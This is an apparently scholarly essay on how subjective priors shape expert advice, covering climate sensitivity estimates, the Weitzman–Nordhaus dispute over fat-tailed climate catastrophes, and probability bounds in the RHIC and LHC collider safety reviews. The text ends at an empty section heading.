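Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 with the familiar argument that unelected experts shouldn't set a democracy's goals. He answers the argument from inductive risk by saying that scientists can hedge. They can weaken a claim, or include the uncertainty in it, until it is beyond reasonable doubt, and then they no longer have to weigh the consequences of a mistake. The laboratory could report that the chance of a contaminated vial is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on the prior. The physician would then know that the test hasn't settled her question.

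Hedging works as well for data and models as it does for priors. A climate scientist can say that S is probably between 1.2 and 3.7°C if the assessment's ice-age figures are right, and between 2.6 and 4.7°C if Tierney and colleagues' figures are right. But someone still has to decide which alternatives to include, and a report that included all of them would be too vague to be useful. Betz's defence therefore gives an adviser a good reason to disclose her choices of prior, data and model, but no reason to treat the prior more strictly than the data or the model.

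### Judgement that a scientist can't fully explain

Majszak (2025) argues in *Beyond values* that this debate has focused too much on values. Scientists use their values to settle what matters, but they use other personal resources to deal with uncertainty about what is possible and what is true.

Climate scientists have to represent clouds and other processes that are too small for their models to simulate directly, and they adjust these representations until the model behaves well. This takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by working with a particular model and can't pass on in words. Majszak's second example is climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Models disagree about which parts have tipping points, but experts have estimated how likely several are by combining model results, data and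 theory, a step that Majszak attributes to intuition.

A modeller who relies on tacit knowledge can record each adjustment she makes, even if she can't say how she knew to make it, and others can repeat it. But when an expert arrives at a probability for a tipping point by intuition, nobody can retrace the steps. A subjective prior may come from either tacit knowledge or intuition. Its formula is always easy to write down, but the reason for choosing it may be as opaque as any intuition.

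In another respect, a prior is easier to inspect than a model. As Schmidt pointed out, anyone can change an explicit prior and work out the consequences. The years of decisions about which processes a climate model should represent well are hard to undo. An adviser who bans chosen priors but relies on such a model therefore removes the judgement that outsiders could most easily have checked.

When advisers report a model's results without adding their own judgement, they can leave out uncertainty about the model itself, as happened early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Confidence in Covid-19 models* (Nguyen 2024) examines Report 9, which a team at Imperial College London produced for the British government in March 2020. Its simulation projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the disease. When the team varied some inputs, such as how many people each infected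 person would infect, the projection ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. But the report didn't discuss how far the simulation as a whole might differ from reality. For example, the simulation didn't include care homes or crowding in supermarkets.

Nguyen's advice to modellers is "tell me what you think (and why), not (just) what your models say". The IPCC did something like this in 2013, when it lowered the probability attached to a range of model results because the models share errors. Nguyen answers the worry that this replaces a repeatable calculation with personal opinion by arguing that raw results are no more accurate for being mechanical, and that mechanical corrections also depend on judgement. In one such correction, statisticians treat the truth as the model's result plus an unknown error, put a prior on the error, and update it by comparing past results with observations. This needs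 a prior, and also data that nobody had in mid-March 2020. Other methods average several models, and someone has to choose the weights, even if they are equal.

If Nguyen is right, keeping subjective priors out of advice, as the strong reading of Dethier's argument requires, would sometimes make the advice worse. The weak reading only requires advisers not to present those priors as findings. It fits Nguyen's position well, because Nguyen also wants modellers to explain how they got from the model's result to their own conclusion.

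Isaac, in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Choice*, would go further and let the policymaker supply some of the judgement. Isaac's example is a line of economic models. Suppose a government wants to raise national income by 2%. Each unit of stimulus raises income by 1% on average, but the true effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A larger stimulus brings average income closer to the target and also makes the outcome less predictable. The government's expected loss is:

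loss = γ × (average shortfall)² + (1 − γ) × (variance of income)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the government cares about hitting the target compared with avoiding surprises. If γ is 0.5, the best policy is 1.6 units of stimulus. If γ is 0.2, it is 1 unit, and if γ is 0, as in Milton Friedman's approach, it is zero. Two economists who agree about the economy can see that they disagree only about γ, which is for the government to decide. Isaac would treat the policymaker's prior the same way, as an explicit part of the model that people can argue over.

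This would suit the flood example, where a council could enter its own a and b. But the prior differs from γ, because people can be mistaken about a river in a way that they can't be mistaken about how much they dislike surprises. Isaac also doubts that the method can be extended to climate policy, because the large models are too complicated for this kind of analysis, and with the simple ones the debate tends to return to the probabilities.

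### What new observations can correct

A prior gives the analyst more freedom than the other choices do. She can't assume that the ice age was 12°C colder than the present if no competent study supports that, but when the evidence is thin she can find a prior that yields almost any answer. This freedom is a good reason to make her defend the prior, but it doesn't distinguish a well-defended prior from a well-defended choice of data.

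A more promising difference is that later observations can expose a bad choice of data or model. Other researchers have already criticised the ice-age reconstruction by Tierney and colleagues, and new samples could show whether the planet was 5 or 6°C colder. But if the disputed prior concerns outcomes that nobody has observed, later observations may never show that it is wrong.

Evidence can in principle help us choose between models, but some tests are weak. In one such test, Marvel and Webb used the ice-age evidence and modern warming to compare the simple model with the one that includes α. Someone who starts by thinking the two models equally likely ends up 57% confident in the more complicated one if she uses the assessment's ice-age figures, but 48% confident if she uses Tierney and colleagues'. The result also depends on the priors for the quantities inside each model.

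A conflict between two bodies of evidence may also not be visible in the answer. An analyst normally combines them by multiplying their likelihoods. If they favour different values of λ, the product is largest in the small region where they overlap, so the combined range can look precise because of the conflict. Marvel and Webb call this the "Twin Peaks" problem. The narrow range is justified if the analyst is confident that both bodies of evidence measure the same thing, but it is misleading if they don't, and her judgement about whether they do is another prior.

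Observations can also count against a prior. Before anyone looked at the town's records, the flat prior gave a century without floods a probability of only 1%, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gave it about 6%, and Beta(0.1, 0.9) gave it 59%. The flood-free record therefore favours the third prior over the first by about 60 to 1. That ratio is weaker evidence for the lowest of the three estimates than it looks, because the same comparison favours even more extreme priors. Beta(0.01, 0.99) gave a flood-free century a probability of 95%, and it now puts next year's chance of a flood at 0.01%. A prior on which floods are impossible gave a flood-free century a probability of 100%, the highest any prior can give.

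Until a flood happens, then, this test favors priors that come close to ruling floods out. A single flood would refute the prior that gave floods zero probability, but by then the town would be under water. A council can't use the test to learn whether its river is safe or just hasn't flooded so far.

The distinction between correctable and uncorrectable choices is therefore useful, but it doesn't neatly separate priors from data and models. Others can check the hydrologist's prior, which she based on 500 years of records from similar rivers. The assumption that λ will be the same in a much warmer world is part of the model, yet ice-age evidence can't confirm it without a further assumption about how cold and warm climates compare.

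It also matters whether observations arrive in time to correct a choice. Isaac describes two imaginary models of how cane toads spread across Australia. One extends the trend of their past movements, while the other starts from how far a toad can hop. Biologists could wait and see which predicts better, but a government deciding how much to spend on culling toads this year can't. For this year's budget, the choice between the models is as open as one that no observation will ever correct.

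The objection succeeds against any rule that bans only priors. An adviser who discloses her prior but says nothing about a questionable choice of data can mislead a government just as badly. The remaining difference is in what she can recommend next. If her estimate of S depends on the temperature of the ice age, she can advise the government to pay for measurements that would help. But she may have no study to suggest if her estimate of the flood risk depends on a prior for an event that has never happened and she knows of no similar rivers.

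## How did Weitzman and Nordhaus treat climate catastrophes the data cannot rule out?

Nobody has lived through 10°C of global warming, so there is no data on how likely it is or how much of the economy would survive it. Economists who calculate how much to spend on cutting emissions still have to decide how to treat such outcomes. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued that they could outweigh everything else in the calculation. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built DICE, a widely used model of the economics of climate change, thought it better to leave the worst of them out.

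### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compares the present with a date about two centuries away. Let C be future consumption, meaning everything people use minus the harm from climate change, as a multiple of consumption today. Its utility is:

U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for η. At that value, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is today to people who have a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth. Marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

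Weitzman asks how much present consumption people should give up to provide one extra unit in the future with certainty. The answer is β × E[C^(−η)], where E is the average over possible futures and β is a discount for impatience. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, which measures growth between the two dates, and suppose that Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If people know s, a standard formula gives:

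β × E[C^(−η)] = β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

This is finite for any value of s. Weitzman's change is to treat s as unknown. In the climate interpretation, s loosely represents how strongly the planet amplifies a shock, as climate sensitivity does. An analyst who has to learn s from n past observations of growth needs a prior for it, and Weitzman uses:

prior(s) ∝ s^(−k)

A larger k puts less weight on high values of s. Weitzman chose this form because it doesn't depend on the units of measurement, so it is an objective prior in the tradition of Jeffreys.

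At very high values of s, the likelihood of the observations falls off as s^(−n), so the posterior falls off as s^(−(n + k)). Averaging the normal distribution over this posterior gives a Student t distribution for Y:

density of Y at y ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (nv)]^(−(n + k)/2)

Here v is the average squared distance of the past observations from μ. The curve resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. A standard normal variable has about 3 chances in 10 million of landing more than five units below its mean. For a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to n + k = 11, the chance is about 3 in 10,000, roughly a thousand times greater.

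The expected value is then infinite. As y falls towards minus infinity, its density declines only as a power of |y|, while marginal utility, exp(−ηy), grows exponentially and eventually outweighs that decline. Taken literally, the formula implies that people should pay any price for a small but certain improvement in the future. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem" and showed that it doesn't require growth to be normally distributed.

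### Why more data does not help

The value of the extra unit, conditional on s, grows as exp(η²s²/2). The prior declines as s^(−k), and each observation multiplies the posterior at high values of s by only about 1/s. A thousand observations therefore multiply it by about s^(−1000), but the exponential still grows faster than this factor shrinks.

More data confines the problem to more extreme outcomes. With 100 degrees of freedom instead of 10, the t distribution gives only about four times the normal probability beyond five units, but it still gives more than a million times the normal probability beyond ten. Analysts learn mostly about ordinary outcomes from observations, while the utility function gives the most weight to outcomes far outside that range.

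Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, traces the posterior's fat tail to the fat tail of the prior. He also sees no good argument that consumption growth has a scale parameter of this kind. He notes that the maximum entropy rule would give a prior that declines exponentially. That would remove the power-law tail, but if growth is normally distributed, the expected value would still be infinite, because exp(η²s²/2) grows faster than an exponential in s declines. The expected value is finite only if the prior declines about as fast as a bell curve, and it then depends on how wide the analyst makes the curve. Weitzman says more generally, in a footnote, that any prior thin enough to remove the infinity contains strong assumptions, and that the result depends critically on them.

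### The bound on losses

Weitzman didn't think any society should pay an infinite price to avoid a catastrophe. To get a finite price, he set a floor on consumption, which he derived from what people would pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, as a multiple of present consumption. Studies of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a V of around 100 for an individual life. Weitzman thought the figure for civilisation must be much higher, and tried 1,000 as an example. With η = 2, the floor is 1 / (1 + V) of present consumption, so consumption can't fall below about 1% of its present level if V is 100, or 0.1% if V is 1,000.

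The same assumptions lead to a simple formula for the share of consumption, w, that people would give up to remove a probability p of total catastrophe:

w = pV / (1 + pV)

| Probability of catastrophe | V = 100 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.05% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

Weitzman himself gives the figure of 83%. An economist who used the lowest probability and the lower V would recommend paying half a percent. Weitzman concludes that removing the infinity doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the finite answer depends on limits that nobody knows how to set.

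Weitzman offered rough probabilities of extreme warming. The IPCC's 2007 report cited 22 studies of climate sensitivity, whose 95% upper limits averaged 7°C, and from their tails he judged that there was about a 1% chance of a value above 10°C. He then allowed for carbon dioxide and methane that warming might release from soils and the seabed. This raised the temperature with a 5% chance of being exceeded from 7°C to 11.5°C, and the one with a 1% chance from 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded these results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They also depend more on the choice of prior than they appear to, since the IPCC's usual convention in that report was to put a flat prior on climate sensitivity, which fattens the upper tail.

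### Nordhaus's reasons for leaving catastrophes out

Dethier quotes a 2007 book in which Nordhaus says his model assumes "no genuinely catastrophic outcomes" that would wipe out humanity or destroy civilisation. In the same passage, Nordhaus stressed how uncertain such outcomes were and gave several reasons for setting them aside, without claiming to know they were impossible.

One argument for leaving these outcomes out of a model was that nobody knows how unlikely they are, so a modeller has no basis for an informed probability. This is a good reason to distrust any particular number, including zero, and omitting an outcome leads to the same recommendation as assigning it a probability of zero.

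Nordhaus also thought that a single modeller, with one perspective, can't allow for every uncertainty, and that panels of people with different kinds of expertise are better placed to do so. That seems sensible, but it works only if the panel takes up the question. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank 2017) describes how a working group of the Obama administration estimated the harm from carbon dioxide emissions. The group averaged the results of DICE and two other models. It decided against Weitzman's approach because economists disagreed about it and because its results were very sensitive to the assumptions. DICE includes some severe losses, based on a survey of experts, but rules out total loss. The group therefore relied on modellers to account for the worst outcomes, which Nordhaus had left to panels.

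Dethier draws a further reason from Nordhaus's 2013 book: governments can act on today's best estimates and revise their policies when surprises arrive. Weitzman's answer is that the climate responds to emissions over centuries, so by the time a government learns that it was wrong, it may be too late to do much about it. He admitted that a government also can't easily recover what it has spent on clean energy that turns out to be unnecessary.

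### Nordhaus's case against the theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, also attacked the theorem's assumptions. With Weitzman's utility function and no floor, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of a collision were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. No society behaves like this, and it's hard to see why one should. Weitzman agreed that the function needs a floor, but he and Nordhaus disagreed over whether anyone could choose it well enough to trust the results.

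Nordhaus argued that Weitzman had misused the 22 studies by averaging their upper limits. If one study had 10 observations and another had 10,000, averaging their limits would give a margin of error more than 15 times too wide, because the small study would count as much as the large one. The right method is to combine the studies' evidence before calculating the limit. Averaging the limits would be correct only if all the studies used exactly the same data. The 22 studies differ, but they share some data and methods, so treating them as independent would make the margin of error too narrow.

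Nordhaus then tried to put a ceiling on climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Antarctic ice cores record temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. Each drives the other, so a simple comparison of the two exaggerates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. Nordhaus could therefore use the resulting estimate, about 11°C, as an upper limit, and he proposed cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. This would still leave the harm from 12°C of warming unknown. Weitzman had already answered that even if physics limits temperature, economists know so little about the harm at high temperatures that losses are unbounded for practical purposes.

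For his last piece of evidence, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found that wars and turmoil in commodity prices caused most of the worst ones. Very large falls were rare enough that he calculated expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he thought was higher than people's normal aversion to risk. Frank objects that this assumes future climate catastrophes will resemble past disasters that had other causes. The countries in the record could also trade with and borrow from a world that was still functioning, and their people could flee to it.

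### When can policy change the tail?

Nordhaus's most important objection is that the dismal theorem contains no policies. The harm from asteroids might have a very fat tail, but if no policy could prevent the worst collisions, the tail would give a government no reason to prefer one policy to another. Dethier argues that Weitzman's model gives no reason to spend money on the climate rather than on anything else that would also raise future consumption slightly.

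Other critics had pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit saved doesn't mean people should save everything. If a society could set aside a tenth of its consumption and be certain of having it in two centuries, future consumption could never fall below that amount, and the next unit saved would have a finite value. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can guarantee a transfer of wealth through a climate catastrophe. In his version, spending changes the probabilities instead.

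Let *a* be the amount that society spends on cutting emissions. Millner assumes that at high temperatures, the probability density of warming T declines as T^(−f(a)). The function f(a) therefore measures how thin the tail is after that spending, and it either rises or stays the same as *a* increases. He assumes that consumption falls as T^(−γ), where γ measures how steeply damage rises with temperature, and keeps Weitzman's utility function. Very high temperatures then contribute to the calculation roughly in proportion to:

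T^(γ(η − 1)) × T^(−f(a))

The sum of these contributions is finite only if the overall power of T is below −1, which gives Millner's condition:

f(a) > 1 + γ(η − 1)

DICE uses γ = 2. If society spends enough to hold carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level, eventual warming equals climate sensitivity. In one well-known model, the probability of high sensitivity declines as T^(−2), so f(a) = 2. The condition becomes 2 > 1 + 2(η − 1), which is true only if η is below 1.5, so Weitzman's η of 2 is too high. Millner concludes that if η is above 1.5, the best policy in this model holds carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level. With Weitzman's later estimate of the damage, γ ≈ 6.7, η would have to be below 1.15 to meet the condition.

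A result like this would justify much stricter climate policy only if more spending makes f(a) larger. If f(a) stays at 2 however much society spends and η is above 1.5, expected utility is minus infinity under every policy, so the calculation can't rank them. Nordhaus's point about asteroids then applies to the climate as well.

The value f(a) = 2 also depends partly on a judgement about λ. Because climate sensitivity S is inversely proportional to the size of λ, any distribution with positive probability density at λ = 0 produces a tail that declines as 1/S². Even the flat prior on λ, which favours low sensitivity, produces this tail. An analyst can thin it further only by judging that values of λ very close to zero are even less probable than the flat prior makes them.

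Millner doesn't regard the theorem as robust if we read it narrowly. Very high sensitivity takes a long time to have its full effect, so in a simple physical model warming by any given date is limited, however high S is. But the standard damage formulas imply that people would still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption falls to zero at a lower temperature, the dismal result can hold again. He thinks the utility function is the main difficulty. Other functions give finite answers, but society then has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, which climate data can't determine.

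### Testing the models for fat tails

Weitzman's model was deliberately simple. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021; journal version 2022) looked for the same behaviour in DICE, FUND and PAGE, the three models that the American working group had used. They ran each model 100,000 times with randomly drawn inputs and calculated the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They then estimated a "tail index" for the results. A lower index means a fatter tail, and an index below 1 means the true average is infinite. Calculating the average directly could not reveal this, because the average of any finite number of runs is finite.

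The more reliable estimators put the index above 6 for DICE and between about 3 and 4 for PAGE, so neither had a fat tail. For FUND, the index was mostly below 1 when the discount rate was low and above 1 when it was high. A high rate thins the tail because the greatest uncertainty lies in the distant future. Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon. The index for these estimates was between about 1.0 and 1.3, and the uncertainty was too large to exclude a value below 1. A later abstract of the study describes this as "qualified support" for the theorem.

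The thin tails are weak evidence against Weitzman. In PAGE, modellers draw the uncertain inputs from triangular distributions with fixed upper and lower limits, so more extreme values never occur. These limits are themselves priors. Dethier objects more generally that such tests can't answer Weitzman, who was criticising the assumptions on which economists build these models. FUND's result is more informative because it shows that a detailed model can produce the problem without Weitzman's particular assumptions about s.

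A fat tail doesn't mean that society should spend without limit, though. Anthoff and Tol's earlier study using FUND, *Climate policy under fat-tailed risk* (2014), tested four other rules for choosing a carbon tax. By all four, results improved rapidly as the tax rose from zero to a modest level, then gradually worsened when it became too high.

### Bridgers and splitters

Dethier thinks that much of this literature has misunderstood the dispute. Weitzman and Nordhaus both thought that a collapse of civilisation was very unlikely and that nobody could say how unlikely. They disagreed about what an economist should do with that uncertainty, which Dethier calls a question of method.

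He compares it with the philosophical debate about higher-order uncertainty, and the example of someone who does a sum after taking a drug that impairs arithmetic. "Splitters" say that if the sum does support the answer, this person may still believe it while doubting that they should. "Bridgers" say that the doubt should make them less confident in the answer itself.

Nordhaus resembles a splitter, since he would use the best current estimate and keep the doubts about it separate. A splitter would estimate s from the data and keep the normal distribution. Weitzman resembles a bridger, who would average over possible values of s and get the fatter-tailed t distribution. Splitters have to accept that someone can reasonably believe a thing and also believe that they shouldn't. Bridgers have trouble finding a rule that doesn't lead to contradiction or to doubting everything. The dismal theorem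 looks like an economic case of the bridgers' problem, because doubt about one parameter dominates the whole calculation.

Philosophers ask what it is rational to believe, so it would be odd for them to choose an answer by its practical results. Economists, however, are choosing a procedure for advising governments, and Dethier thinks cost and feasibility are proper reasons for choosing one. If including fat tails made no difference to policy, economists should use Nordhaus's method because it is simpler. Dethier recommends building models that work out systematically what each approach implies.

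The dispute is partly about facts. Nordhaus's ceiling on warming and his history of economic collapses are empirical arguments, and Weitzman accepted that strong prior knowledge of a limit on total losses would be a legitimate way to resolve the problem. But neither of Nordhaus's arguments establishes that limit, so Dethier is right that the rest of the dispute depends mostly on the choice of method.

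### Should every catastrophe get the same treatment?

Weitzman's reasoning applies to more than the climate. He listed about half a dozen other dangers, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. Dethier argues that economists have to treat them all the same way. If a model gives a fat tail to climate catastrophe but ignores other dangers whose probabilities are just as obscure, it will make spending on the climate look better than it would if the model gave fat tails to all of them or to none.

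Suppose that climate change has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation within 200 years. If there are no other dangers, removing this risk raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%. If other, independent dangers have a 50% chance of destroying civilisation in that time, removing the climate risk raises the chance of survival only from 49.5% to 50%, which is half the gain. Dethier notes that this reasoning is incomplete, because people who already face one risk often become more averse to others.

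Weitzman had an answer to part of this. He thought evolution gives us some prior reason to doubt that genetically modified crops could overrun wild species, since countless mutations have already occurred in nature. For asteroids, we have observations of their orbits and past collisions. In his terms, crops have a high k and asteroids have a high n, while climate change has little of either. He concluded that a climate catastrophe was thousands of times more probable than the impact of a very large asteroid over the same period. This is compatible with Dethier's demand for a consistent method, because the same method can give different dangers very different probabilities. But his answer requires a judgement about k for each danger, and Weitzman admitted that his comparison might be "little more than raw intuition".

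### Frank's argument for including fat tails

Dethier's objection to resting expert advice on a chosen prior seems to count against Weitzman. Frank argues that advisers may still be obliged to include fat tails, because they have a duty to state uncertainty honestly and a duty to manage inductive risk.

If an economist believes that the tail is fat, honesty requires her to say so. Her choice is harder when the evidence permits both a fat tail and a thin one. In principle she could give the government every version of the analysis and let it choose, but Frank doubts that this is always practical. Officials may be unable to use so many technical results, and then she has to choose for them. She should consider which mistake would be worse. The government may set its carbon tax too high if she wrongly assumes a fat tail, but it may fail to prevent a catastrophe if she wrongly assumes a thin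 one. Frank thinks the second mistake is much worse, so the economist should use the fat tail.

The choice can greatly affect the advice. Frank reports that the economist Simon Dietz ran the PAGE model with severe climate damage and losses capped at 99% of consumption. With no special effort to cut emissions, he estimated the average harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $445 under one set of assumptions about discounting and risk aversion, and $346 under another. The working group's estimate from the same model, at a discount rate of 2.5%, was about $43, though the two studies' assumptions differ too much for an exact comparison. Dietz's results also count against Weitzman's suggestion that fat tails make the argument over discounting secondary.

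Frank admits that his argument is weak in treating a distribution as either permissible or not, because the evidence may support one permissible distribution better than another. An adviser would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for the sake of caution. Frank also recognises that society could ruin itself by paying to prevent something extremely improbable, and he relies on a sensible limit on the value of civilisation to avoid this.

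An expected-utility calculation already gives a catastrophe great weight because it is so bad. If an adviser also raises its probability for that reason, she counts the same harm twice, and the government can't correct for this unless she explains what she did. Frank can reply that she is only choosing between two probabilities that the evidence allows. That may justify her recommendation, but it gives her no grounds for saying that the evidence established the fatter tail. On the weak reading of Dethier's rule, she may recommend a policy that guards against catastrophe if she says that caution influenced her choice of distribution.

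### Is leaving a catastrophe out a choice of prior?

Leaving an outcome out of the calculation has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Weitzman complained that when economists find a probability small and imprecise, they set it precisely to zero. A prior of zero would be a more extreme belief than anything in Weitzman's paper, because no evidence can ever raise it. Nordhaus plainly didn't hold that belief, since he expected surprises and wanted governments to learn from them. He treated the omission as a convention about what to put in a model.

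Such conventions are often harmless. An economist can leave asteroids out of a model of climate policy without changing which policy comes out best, if their probability is the same whatever the government does about emissions and they don't much alter the value of its other options. But emissions do affect the chance of extreme warming, so an economist who leaves out such warming is assuming that the policies under comparison change that chance too little to matter.

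This is a strong assumption, because by the formula for w, removing a catastrophe is worth less than 1% of consumption only if its probability is below about 1 in 10,000 when V is 100, or 1 in 100,000 when V is 1,000. An adviser who says she left catastrophe out because nobody knows its probability has still relied on a judgement about that probability. If she includes it, she needs a probability, and the climate record is little help in choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

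## Do probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes report more than a prior?

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. Physicists had no record of such disasters from which to calculate a probability, but they did have evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays.

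### The Moon as evidence

The most discussed fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could absorb nearby nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that this would require four separate conditions, each unlikely on physical grounds. They also cited the Moon's survival as evidence that high-energy nuclear collisions don't readily make dangerous strangelets. Cosmic rays have caused about 10^28 such collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface, while RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years.

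This comparison depends on assumptions about strangelets. Cosmic rays hit the Moon at great speed, so a strangelet made there would be moving fast and might break up before it came to rest. One made at RHIC could be almost stationary. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) uses the review's figures to calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster over a ten-year run. The limit is about 1 in 50 billion, 1 in 500,000 or 1 in 100,000, depending on which of three sets of assumptions is used.

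Dar, De Rújula and Heinz reported in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the Moon's survival could be consistent with a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over five years. They got a much tighter limit, 1 in 50 million over ten years, from the rate at which stars explode, because strangelets drifting in space would end up inside stars and destroy them. Jaffe and colleagues point out that this limit fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star. The limits from the Moon alone differ by a factor of tens of millions, depending on what a physicist assumes about a form of matter nobody has seen.

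Even a sound limit only bounds a risk and doesn't estimate it. In a note added in 2015, Kent explained that the review's limits correspond to a risk at which the Moon would on average have produced one dangerous strangelet by now. At that risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. If b is the limit and r is the true risk at RHIC, the Moon's chance of surviving is e^(−r/b). The table uses the weakest of the three limits, 1 in 100,000.

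| True risk at RHIC | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.99% |

The Moon's survival is strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000, but it barely helps anyone choose between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. A physicist who believes the risk is 1 in a billion must rely on theory, which here acts as the prior. This prior rests on well-tested physics, and Kent accepts that if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero.

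### How small is small enough?

Kent mainly criticizes how physicists described these limits. Multiplying a probability by the world's population, then about 6 billion, gives an expected number of deaths. The limit from exploding stars allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest lunar limit allows up to 60,000. Kent argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a limit of that size can't be reassuring by itself.

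In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues nevertheless wrote that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed this claim after Kent objected, and in the revised version they declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original version, and knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek approval again.

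For comparison, Kent used British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept a risk above 1 in a million per year of killing about five people. Applied to the death of everyone on Earth, the same standard gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 per year. Kent grants that the benefits of research might justify a higher risk, but that would be a reason to accept the risk, not to call it negligible. The public and its government should also decide how much risk is acceptable, but in this case the physicists whom the laboratory consulted had largely decided it.

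Kent found an older case in which the probability seems to have had no basis. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded 3 in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. The physicists who studied the danger had argued that ignition was not reasonable to expect, but gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

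### When the safety argument may be wrong

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised similar fears in 2008, mainly about microscopic black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic-ray collisions had already equalled 100,000 LHC research programmes on the Earth, and 10^31 in the visible universe. But black holes made by cosmic rays might fly through the Earth, while those made at the LHC could stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore studied stars dense enough to stop black holes made by cosmic rays. These stars have lasted far longer than they could have if such black holes were dangerous.

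Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what such an argument entitles us to believe. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The symbol ¬A means that the argument is unsound. A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose that probability is 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the second term, P(X | ¬A)P(¬A), is 1 in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. In Dethier's terms, Ord and colleagues are bridgers, because their doubts about the reasoning change the probability itself.

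There is some evidence about P(¬A), the probability that an argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that leading ones do. They also note that the argument from exploding stars takes about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3%. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below 1 in 10^12 per year.

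For P(X | ¬A) there is nothing comparable, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have "very little idea" what it should be. An analyst has to choose it. If the other two numbers stay the same, her choice determines the answer:

| Chosen P(X given that the argument is unsound) | Resulting P(X) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

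Jaffe and colleagues give a reason to choose a low value. They say that the odd assumptions that would defeat the argument from the Moon would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Similarly, a mistake in a proof that a bridge will stand doesn't usually mean that the bridge will fall. If the argument fails, the probability of catastrophe returns to what it was without the argument, which for strangelets was already small. The formula still shows that a report can't justify a figure of 1 in a billion unless its readers can rule out mistakes with similar confidence or have separate grounds for thinking a mistake would be harmless. It doesn't show that the colliders were dangerous.

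Independent safety arguments lower the estimated risk, because a catastrophe would then require all of them to fail. The LHC's defenders had several arguments, although some relied on the same physics. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply is sensible, but it assumes that the two risks are equal, and that assumption is another prior.

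### Can a quiet record separate safe from dangerous?

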